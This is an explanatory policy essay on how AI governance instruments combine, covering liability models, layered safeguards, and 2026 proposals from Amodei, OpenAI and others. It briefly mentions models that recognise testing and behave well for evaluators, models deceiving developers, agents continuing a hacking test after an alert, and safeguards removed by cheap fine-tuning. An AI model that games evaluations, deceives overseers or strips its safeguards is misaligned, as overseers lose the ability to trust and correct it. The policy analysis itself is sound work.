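The assumption that companies understand their own risks fits AI less well. A developer knows the most about its own tests, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Shavell extends the model to risks that only the regulator knows about. The standard should be stricter if companies underestimate such a risk, and liability alone is best if they overestimate it enough. OpenAI's staff misjudged their agents in June 2026, so underestimation is a realistic concern.

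Shavell also assumes that all firms have the same assets and are equally likely to be sued. But a small firm that fine-tunes a model has far less to lose than OpenAI, so liability affects its behaviour less and a safety standard is more necessary. The FRONTIER Act instead exempts small firms.

A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), lists administrative costs as a fourth factor, alongside knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. Courts need to act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have caused any.

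### When nobody knows what a court will require

Combining liability with safety regulation can also help when companies can pay every claim. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the American Economic Review in 1990) examines negligence cases in which a company has to choose its precautions without knowing how much care the court will require.

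More precautions save the company money by reducing the expected harm and making a court less likely to find it negligent. Suppose the ideal spending on precautions is $10 million. At that level, $5 million of expected harm would remain, and spending another $1 million would prevent $1 million of it. The company thinks a court could require anything from $2 million to $18 million, with every amount equally likely.

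If the company spends $10 million, it has a 50 percent chance of being liable, so spending another $1 million saves it about $500,000 by reducing harm. The extra spending also lowers its chance of being liable by one sixteenth, which is worth about $310,000. The total saving of $810,000 is less than the extra $1 million, so the company spends less than $10 million.

Suppose the company knows the court will require between $8 million and $12 million. Spending another $1 million then lowers its chance of being liable by 25 percentage points, which is worth $1.25 million. The total saving rises to $1.75 million, so the company spends more than the ideal amount. Companies therefore spend too much on care when they are slightly unsure what the court will require, and too little when they are very unsure.

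A legal minimum helps in the second situation. In the model, companies assume that no court will require less than the minimum. If the minimum is $5 million, the company in the first example expects a court to require between $5 million and $18 million. The two savings at $10 million then add up to $1 million, so the company spends the ideal $10 million. A minimum of $10 million would make it spend too much. If the company were already spending too much, a minimum that narrowed the range further would make it spend even more.

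The figures in this example are invented, but within the model it is generally true that when liability and a minimum standard work well together, the minimum should be below the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treated the claim that regulation can correct negligence in this way as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

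AI developers probably face great legal uncertainty because courts have decided few cases about autonomous agents. Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering as their example of a technology with unclear legal standards, and AI is similar. A minimum standard that helps now could become excessive once courts settle what reasonable care means.

If developers expect courts to treat compliance with the regulatory minimum as proof of reasonable care, they have little reason to do more. Shavell notes that meeting regulatory requirements generally doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. A law that made compliance a complete defence would therefore remove much of the benefit of combining regulation with liability.

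Neither model supports a low minimum standard for catastrophic risks. Liability can't make up for a weak standard when the damage would far exceed a developer's assets, as in the last row of Shavell's example. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a separate reason to combine liability with regulation, which is that compensation is inadequate when victims die. A modest minimum backed by liability therefore suits a faulty hiring tool better than a model that could help design a pathogen.

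### Which pairs fit together?

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky considered a wider range of instruments in their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*. They argued that several instruments usually protect the environment better than one, provided that governments choose the combination carefully. *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair's abridged version of the book's concluding chapter, warns against a "kitchen sink" approach because companies can comply with only so many rules, enforcement uses public money, and some instruments undermine one another.

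Voluntary efforts usually complement a rule that sets a minimum result. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme encouraged companies to cut toxic releases further than the law required. The legal limits still applied to companies that didn't join, which stopped them from polluting more while others cut back. Similarly, a law could require every frontier developer to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while some developers also invite outside evaluators to examine near misses. The combination works less well if the law prescribes a particular technology, because companies then have little room to do better.

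A carbon tax conflicts with a rule requiring particular energy-saving equipment, because the tax lets each company find its cheapest way to cut emissions and the rule removes that choice. Liability for AI can conflict with detailed rules in the same way. In the earlier example of a faulty medical chatbot, the fine-tuner could prevent the harm for $200,000. A law requiring the developer to retrain the model instead would prevent the same harm for $600,000.

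A rule conflicts with an economic instrument when it fixes the method or leaves companies no useful choice about how much to do. Shavell's standard can work alongside liability, which Gunningham and Sinclair class as an economic instrument like a tax, because the standard is only a minimum. Many companies exceed it, so they still decide how much more to do.

Whether other instruments strengthen each other depends on the setting. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. It relied on training, peer pressure and increasingly stern letters, but some operators ignored them. After five years, the institute turned to the federal nuclear regulator, which could close a plant. The safety pact that state legislators asked AI companies to form in September 2026 could work similarly, but Congress has not given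 any agency clear authority to shut down a reckless frontier developer.

The order in which instruments apply can matter as much as the choice of instruments. Outside testing can prevent a dangerous release if it happens before the developer publishes the model's weights, but after that it can only warn people about the danger.

Gunningham and Sinclair generally prefer to start with mild measures and hold stronger ones in reserve. Their later *Smart regulation* (2017) makes exceptions for imminent irreversible harm and for cases where a regulator has only one chance to influence a company. Publishing dangerous model weights would fall under the first exception because it can't be undone, which is also why Ostrom's graduated sanctions don't suit it.

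There is little systematic evidence that the approach produces better results. Gunningham and Sinclair report that Canada and the European Union adopted the term "smart regulation", but that policymakers have often taken a "grab bag" of tools and ignored the advice about choosing compatible ones. Van Erp, Faure and colleagues offer a more concrete precedent in the United States, where safety rules are combined with civil liability for oil pollution. Shavell, and Kolstad and colleagues, analysed this pair of instruments. Oil spills, like AI accidents, can cost more than the responsible company owns.

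### How much protection do three layers provide?

Safeguards can cover one another's gaps, as many people expect, but they can also have gaps in the same place. *Scoping AI Governance* compares safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese to argue for several kinds of regulation, while warning that the regulations can interfere with one another.

Suppose a developer's safety team, an outside auditor and a regulator each miss 20 percent of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, 0.8 percent of dangerous cases get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

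Now suppose that all three safeguards rely on the developer's report, and that in 10 percent of cases the report leaves out the danger, so all three miss it. For each to miss 20 percent overall, it must miss one ninth of the remaining cases, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a case is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent. That is more than 12 times as high as before, although each safeguard still misses 20 percent of cases by itself.

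The next table compares some ways to improve this arrangement. Each safeguard still misses 20 percent of cases overall.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases that every safeguard misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.8% |
| Three safeguards, with a common cause in 10% of cases | 10.1% |
| Four safeguards, with the same common cause | 10.0% |
| Three safeguards, with a common cause in only 5% of cases | 5.4% |
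| Three safeguards, one of which is independent of the common cause | 2.2% |

Adding a fourth safeguard barely helps if it relies on the same report. Giving one of the original three its own source of information prevents most of the joint failures. Nobody has measured how often AI safeguards fail together, so the 10 percent is only illustrative, but there are several plausible common causes:

- The company, the auditor and the regulator all rely on the developer's own report.
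- A model recognises when somebody is testing it and behaves well for every evaluator.
- A distilled model stays below the compute threshold that triggers the reporting, audit and registration duties.
- Several evaluators use the same benchmark, or the same unreliable AI system to read logs.
- An administration that opposes regulation leaves several enforcement offices without staff.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows the value of a separate source of information, since the victim detected it without OpenAI's help. An AI regulator could similarly avoid relying only on developers by also collecting reports from cloud providers and victims.

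### Scoring 21 instruments against 29 risks

The number of instruments is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect people. In 2026 one analyst tried to measure coverage by scoring 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, Anthropic's safety policy and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, against 29 kinds of risk. For each risk, an instrument scored 0 if it didn't mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific measures and 3 if it backed those measures with enforcement.

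The 609 scores averaged 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight domains, 58 percent of the combinations scored 0 and only 2 percent scored 3. Almost all the 3s came from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The instruments barely covered eleven risks, including models that deceive their developers and crises that require several countries to coordinate.

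Company policies scored higher than the law on technical safety. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 for risks of misalignment and loss of control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The companies' policies scored poorly on economic risks, such as job losses. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so a high score may not last.

The comparison is useful for finding neglected risks, but its overall average is misleading. A risk that one law dealt with thoroughly and the other 20 instruments ignored would average only 0.14, while a risk that all 21 merely mentioned would average 1. The highest score among the instruments that bind a particular company would be more informative.

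The analyst chose the instruments and scored them on their wording, so a score of 3 doesn't show that anyone enforces the rule well. Voluntary declarations lowered the average even though nobody designed them to be enforceable. The analyst apparently didn't count general laws on negligence or hacking. The analyst published the reasons for each score, so others can check them. But the method scores each instrument separately, so it can't show whether two instruments reinforce, duplicate or conflict with each other.

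### Where instruments conflict

Export controls can both help and hinder an international pause. They limit what a country could train if it broke the agreement, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But they encourage China to make its own chips, which would leave American officials with less to offer. They also give Chinese companies that have smuggled chips a good reason to keep inspectors out of their data centres.

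US officials already faced this conflict when they held off blacklisting DeepSeek. The September hotline agreement shows that chip controls don't prevent all cooperation. But inspections would require much more trust, and nobody knows whether China would accept them under the current controls.

A federal law can strengthen state laws by setting a minimum standard, or weaken them by setting a maximum. The original FRONTIER Act would block some state audits without replacing them. A compromise would let developers file one report for all states while each state kept its power to investigate. This would reduce paperwork, but investigators who relied only on the shared report could all miss whatever it left out.

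Compliance costs can concentrate the industry. If a licence costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Some smaller developers would probably leave the market or sell themselves to larger ones.

Concentration could make a voluntary pause easier to arrange. In the earlier pausing game, a developer needed to believe that each of four rivals was about 84 percent likely to stop. With two rivals, 71 percent would be enough. But concentration would create the single points of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, and give the remaining developers more influence over their regulators.

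*Scoping AI Governance* warns that when companies and governments write rules together, the public may assume that officials had a real say even though a few companies made the important decisions. This makes those companies' influence harder to challenge. Licensing could therefore help a pause while weakening independent supervision.

### Can more procedures mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes a more radical claim: regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI systems while making it look better governed. The paper mainly concerns organisations such as banks and hospitals, and describes four ways this could happen:

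- Legal, security, ethics and technical teams share authority, and nobody has a clear final say.
- The organisation creates committees and policies that impress outsiders but can't stop a deployment.
- It relies on vendors for its models and compliance tools, and can't inspect or change them itself.
- Staff need so many approvals that they respond too slowly in an emergency.

All of these are plausible, and the paper draws on older research showing that organisations often adopt formal structures to appear legitimate. But that research supports a weaker claim, that new procedures may fail to improve control. Frimpong argues that they can reduce it, but the paper doesn't test this empirically and instead presents six propositions for others to study.

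The effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of the technology. A bank that buys a complicated model from a vendor may lose control and attract more regulation at the same time, without the regulation causing the loss. One proposition is also nearly true by definition. It predicts governance inversion in organisations that add formal structures without concentrating authority, but Frimpong's definition of losing control already includes a lack of clear authority.

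The incidents of 2026 offer only weak support. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to pass through the Australian government, which resembles the slow response Frimpong describes, but AI regulation didn't cause that delay. OpenAI had few relevant legal duties when its staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June. It later added a 30-minute rule for security alerts, an extra procedure that should make stopping easier.

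Frimpong doesn't oppose regulation and recommends giving specific people clear authority to halt a system. This is sensible even if the hypothesis is wrong, because a committee that can only make recommendations can't stop an agent that is already attacking a website.

Researchers could test Frimpong's hypothesis by running the same emergency drill at companies just above and just below a new law's size threshold, before and after the law takes effect. Suppose both groups initially need four hours to shut down a faulty system, and the unregulated companies still need four afterwards. If the regulated companies then need six, that would support the hypothesis. If they need only two, the law has probably improved their control, even if it also created more committees.

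## Which combinations have been argued for, and how do they hold up?

Most detailed proposals for governing AI combine several instruments, each intended to cover a weakness in another. But every package has one part that the others can't work without.

### Deterrence between rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. It proposes a three-part strategy to address two dangers: a country might use advanced AI to dominate its rivals, and terrorists might use it to make weapons.

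The best-known part is deterrence. If a country seemed close to building AI that would give it decisive power, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country should hold back because it expects the others to stop it.

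Deterrence doesn't work on a terrorist group that has no data centre to attack. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from such groups by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards against misuse. The third part, competitiveness, includes making more chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

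The package depends on governments being able to see what their rivals are training. Suppose a government thinks its rivals have a 60 percent chance of noticing a secret project, and a 50 percent chance of stopping it if they do. The project would then have a 70 percent chance of success, which might be tempting if success meant world dominance. Spreading training over many sites would improve the project's chances further. If deterrence fails in this way, the competitiveness programme ends up preparing countries for the race that deterrence was meant to prevent.

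The opposite mistake is also dangerous, since a government might bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary model. The strategy also calls for good security, which keeps weights from terrorists but hides evidence that could reassure a rival. Agreed inspections would help, though they require some of the trust that deterrence was meant to make unnecessary.

### Controls built into the chips

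Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants poorer countries to keep their access to open models without giving criminals the same freedom. He thinks restricting publication is the wrong remedy, citing an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

His package has four layers, which he sets against five threats. Against someone who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards, for example, they would work like this:

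- **Hardware:** chips record training runs and limit work that lacks an approved record.
- **Software:** developers test a model before release, and someone tests it again after modification.
- **Institutions:** rules require adversarial testing and set norms for releasing models.
- **Liability:** a company that deploys the modified model pays for the harm it causes.

The other threats are distillation, secret large-scale deployment, evasion of sanctions, and large-scale misuse such as cyberattacks. No single layer is enough for all five. Liability gives businesses a reason to be careful but has little effect on terrorists. Controls built into chips can block a job but don't compensate victims. Gomes lists no software measure for evasion of sanctions.

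He also thinks AI will probably need international institutions similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This fits his emphasis on hardware, because inspectors could count and examine chips more easily than copies of a model.

If the hardware layer fails, the rest of the proposal fails too. Gomes's argument for openness assumes that chips will eventually restrain what people do with published weights, but secure versions of these chips are years away, and nobody can recall weights published before then. Older chips would also keep working without the new controls. Gomes acknowledges this transition problem, but it looks worse given a finding he cites that hardware costs for running a model fall by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the hardware for a model that needs $50,000 worth today would cost about $8,400 in five years, which is within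 reach of many people whom no inspector would visit.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for progressively stronger rules during 2026. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he then proposed compulsory outside testing, modelled on the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. In September he also proposed embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and safety talks with China.

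His November essay turns this into an outline for a US law. It targets the danger that AI capabilities, increasingly with the help of AI itself, will advance faster than the work of making them safe. The summaries in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) agree on the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents publicly and may show sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.
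2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
3. Evaluators work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do in large banks.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency can lengthen the wait, and safety work is exempt.
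5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without adequate safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute.

He combines these with measures to preserve the American lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese remote access to data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation. He supports three bills on export controls, according to thezvi. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with them would not protect a company from lawsuits.

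The parts fit together fairly well. A company could write a misleading risk assessment, so evaluators inside the company would check it. Evaluators can only report what they find, so an agency would have the power to act on their findings. An agency may lack a good test for danger, but a waiting period applies whether or not anyone has found a problem. Companies can wait without being overtaken only if foreign rivals are some way behind, and the export controls are meant to keep them there.

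### What would the waiting period do?

The fourth principle is the newest, and an invented example shows how it would work. Suppose each new model takes six months of research to build at today's speed, and each makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did. A company has just finished a model and could use it to build the next one. The table shows when the model's successors would arrive, ignoring the time that training and experiments take however clever the researchers are.

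| | No wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First successor | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Second successor | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Third successor | 5.25 months | 9 months |

Because of the wait, the company has to start each project with an older, slower assistant. By the third successor, it is almost four months behind where it would have been without it, a large part of American companies' usual lead of six to 12 months over Chinese ones.

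But the wait does not stop the acceleration. The third successor arrives six weeks after the second, before the second is available for research. If evaluators need three months to understand each model, they fall behind. To maintain the limit, the agency would have to keep lengthening the wait or use its blocking power.

Everything else therefore depends on the agency. An agency without skilled staff, or one whose political leaders wanted faster progress, could leave the wait at 60 days and set thresholds that no model crosses. thezvi has a related worry about the first two principles, which is that any company that wanted to could satisfy just the letter of a risk-report rule. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its main policy. Compulsory tests also add little if failing one has no consequence.

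### OpenAI's reply

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its two principles are that there should be limits, which may rise over time, on how much smarter than people AI systems become, and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

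The proposal targets a somewhat different problem from Amodei's. Altman and Brockman think people could lose control of a system that became too intelligent for them to understand, even if it shared their values perfectly. Better safety methods or greater human abilities could justify raising the limit. The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

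The two principles need a common scale, and OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. One difficulty is that models predict tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so scores aren't directly comparable between models that split text differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in 16. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on it. A model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in four, has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better.

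Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is more serious for a safety limit, because a company could make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer without changing the model's perplexity score.

Even with a perfect scale, the package would depend on companies keeping an agreement that nobody enforces. Diario TI notes that the package gives governments no specific role, while Amodei would put the decision in law. The proposals are still compatible, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one. An agency that had to set capability thresholds would need a similar measure.

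### Licences backed by insurance

Another proposal combines licensing, independent evaluation, liability and financial backstops to deal with developers that could cause far more harm than they could pay for. A backstop is money from another source, such as compulsory insurance (which Weil favours), a fund to which all developers contribute, or a government guarantee. American nuclear power has worked this way for decades. Reactor operators need a licence and private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the whole industry has to contribute.

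The earlier example of a developer worth $2 billion shows how licensing, insurance and evaluation could work together. The developer had too little to lose to buy a $100 million safeguard against a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Suppose its licence requires $50 billion of insurance cover. If evaluators measure the risk correctly, a fair premium is $500 million. Buying the safeguard would eliminate that premium and save the developer $400 million.

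The result depends on whether the evaluation lets the insurer tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. If it doesn't, the insurer has to charge both the same, and the safeguard no longer lowers the premium. The insurance may even make things worse, because the developer's own $2 billion is now better protected. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers have had this trouble with cyberattacks. No fund could restore the victims of a severe pandemic, so protection against the worst risks has to come mainly from the licence.

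Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (2025), a proposal from Dean Ball's newsletter, is much lighter and has only liability in common with the previous package. It would rely on existing common law for compensation, require large developers to disclose their safety practices and their models' intended behaviour, and stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. It would not regulate how companies develop models. This is a reasonable way to avoid premature rules if serious harm is some years away, but courts could do little if an irreversible accident happened during the three years.

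### A network of institutions

Governments, standards bodies and expert groups have produced many overlapping international rules. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a 2025 report from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, argued against consolidating them under a single authority. The forum involves researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for European Policy Studies. Tanner and colleagues describe the report's aim as expanding the existing institutions so that together they carry out every function international governance needs.

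A later draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, suggests how to keep such a network coherent. It treats some documents as "anchors", which supply common foundations, and others as "hooks", which build on them. For instance, a company might report its practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and reuse much of that material to meet EU transparency duties. This would help small companies most, since they find it hardest to reconcile several sets of rules.

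Singapore shows what one member of a network can do by itself. It matches companies that deploy AI with outside testers, and so many took part that it added an accreditation programme for the testers. Singapore needed no new legislation for this, and other countries can use its testing tools.

The network works only if companies and governments keep sharing information. If a developer kept quiet about a dangerous model, every member could be relying on the same incomplete account. Tanner and colleagues also report a concern that harmonised rules would drift towards the lowest standard everyone accepts. A network has no authority to stop a developer, so it is better suited to problems where countries benefit from one another's best work than to problems where one lenient country can undo everyone's efforts.

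### Which layers does each package miss?

The table compares the packages by layer. It includes the White House accord, the only package that all the leading American companies have signed.

| Package | Chips and cloud | Development and internal use | Model weights | Deployment and use | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Tracking and export controls | Threat of sabotage between states | Protection from theft | Safeguards against misuse | Data; everyday harms |
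| Gomes | Chips that record and limit work | Testing before release | Open, with release norms and registries | Filters and liability | Data; older chips |
| Amodei | Export controls, no remote access from China | Assessments, evaluators, waiting period, blocking | Protection from theft | Blocking before release, liability | Data; foreign open models |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Capability thresholds | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Every layer except development |
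| Licences and insurance | Nothing, unless cloud providers need a licence | Licence and evaluation | Conditions in the licence | Liability and compensation | Chips; data; foreign developers |
| Brookings network | Shared standards | Shared standards and reporting | Shared standards | Shared standards and testers | Enforcement at every layer |
| White House accord | Nothing | Internal controls and outside auditor | Nothing specific | Monitoring | Chips; data; companies that did not sign |

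None of the packages does much about training data, although filtering it is one of the few safeguards that still work reasonably well after a developer publishes a model's weights.

Only Gomes builds his package around open models. The American proposals mostly aim to stop foreign spies from stealing weights, which does nothing about weights that a foreign developer publishes deliberately. Amodei's measures against distillation and chip exports might delay foreign open models but would not prevent them.

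### Are the companies writing their own rules?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The accusation gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress leaked. A senior Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News.

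Hot Air objects that the draft would burden small competitors because it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what Hot Air says current frontier models use. But The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June applied that threshold only to developers that also earned over $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would meet that financial test, so the objection is fair only if the draft dropped it.

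The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a more general reply, relayed by UA.News, that capture usually takes years and happens mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This offers some protection now, but it may not last once an agency is making hundreds of technical decisions that few people follow.

Anthropic has an interest in rules that its competitors would find harder to meet, but that doesn't show whether the rules are good. It is more useful to check who would choose and pay the evaluators. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision suggests that evaluators would be independent, since a bank can't pick its supervisor. The October draft allowed developers to pay their evaluators, which is much closer to ordinary auditing.

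### What if the regulator fails?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Le Pogam's view that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's package protects better against a regulator that lets a dangerous model through than against one that blocks a safe model. If the agency did too little, states could pass stricter laws, victims could still sue, and evaluators inside the company might report the danger. A company whose model the agency had wrongly blocked could rely only on the administrative procedure and the courts.

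Wrongful blocking is a realistic worry after the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models, which lasted 18 days according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). However, no law of the kind Amodei proposes was in place at the time. Such a law could make interventions more predictable if it also replaced the government's improvised powers.

### Is slowing down enough?

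Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's proposal by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." It says some AI safety experts also think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. thezvi similarly criticizes Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example for competitors, arguing that if its best practices are still inadequate, companies that copy them will be inadequate too, and all of them will have raced to build the technology.

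The waiting-period example gives this objection some support, because a fixed delay slows an accelerating process without stopping it, but Amodei's fifth principle could stop it. If no developer could show adequate safeguards for models above a certain threshold, an agency that applied the rule strictly would block them all, much like the pause he rejects. The practical difference from Casar's ban is that a developer would have to persuade an agency to allow more powerful systems, instead of somebody having to persuade Congress.

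### Would China follow?

Hot Air argues that no American law can slow the frontier, because China will not obey it. It points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. It adds that no Chinese company is likely to admit Western auditors. After Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

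A single index is weak evidence that the gap has closed, given that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average in Epoch AI's data. But the objection depends only on whether a Chinese developer could catch up during an American delay.

Amodei replies, and thezvi agrees, that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Chinese officials also appear to see the same danger. Hot Air itself reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of AI that increasingly improves itself. But in September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a plan for building such AI.

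The packages respond to this problem differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on China's fear of sabotage rather than its consent. Amodei wants to negotiate while tightening export controls, which may give China a reason to talk but also to distrust the talks. The networked approach could bring Chinese experts into discussions about standards without anyone giving up much, but a standard would not prevent a secret training run. OpenAI's proposal would need Chinese developers to accept limits based on a measure that an American competitor chose.

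### What is already in force?

Much of what these packages contain is still only a proposal. The table sorts their main parts by status in early December 2026.

| Status | Parts |
|---|---|
| Law | US chip export controls, including the November rule on rental; EU duties for models that pose systemic risk; California's disclosure law; ordinary liability for negligence |
| Voluntary | The White House accord; embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; Anthropic's 14-day wait; OpenAI's promise to publish perplexity scores |
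| Proposed | A US agency that can block unsafe models; a 60- to 90-day wait; licensed evaluators; compulsory insurance; an international agency |
| Dependent on technology not yet deployed | Chips that securely record training or refuse unapproved work; remote verification of another country's training runs |

Gomes's liability layer includes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which he cites for the responsibility of companies that deploy modified models. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

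The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest of the voluntary measures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too, and a committee of the company's board oversees all three layers.

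This structure is sensible and covers training as well as products. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. All four layers are also part of the company or work for it. If a company gave its auditor incomplete records, the board committee might never find out, which is the kind of shared failure that makes several safeguards little better than one.

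Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei, who signed the accord, supports it but argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

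### The next Congress

Any of the American packages would need an act of Congress to become binding. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who favours strong regulation, says Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate legislation requires. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

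Trump opposes binding safety rules, so that second figure matters more. A strict law probably can't reach it at the moment, even though polls show that large majorities of voters in both parties favour AI safety rules. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts gridlock on many proposals and rates chip export controls and children's online safety as the most likely to pass. Export controls may pass first, since Crowell & Moring think Congress might restrict chip exports before the new members arrive.

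The new majority has no shortage of proposals. Besides the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, it is likely to consider several that correspond to parts of the packages:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reporting.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person to do. State liability law would remain in place.
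- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a federal process for testing models and prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls.
- Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.
- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent safety agency and a ban on superintelligence.

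Some Democrats want an immediate pause on advanced AI development. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who wants it to begin on the first day. Others are more cautious, and the party disagrees about licensing, liability and taxes on AI. Its leaders may also give priority to the more familiar issue of electricity bills. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named the effect of data centres on those bills as a priority for the year.

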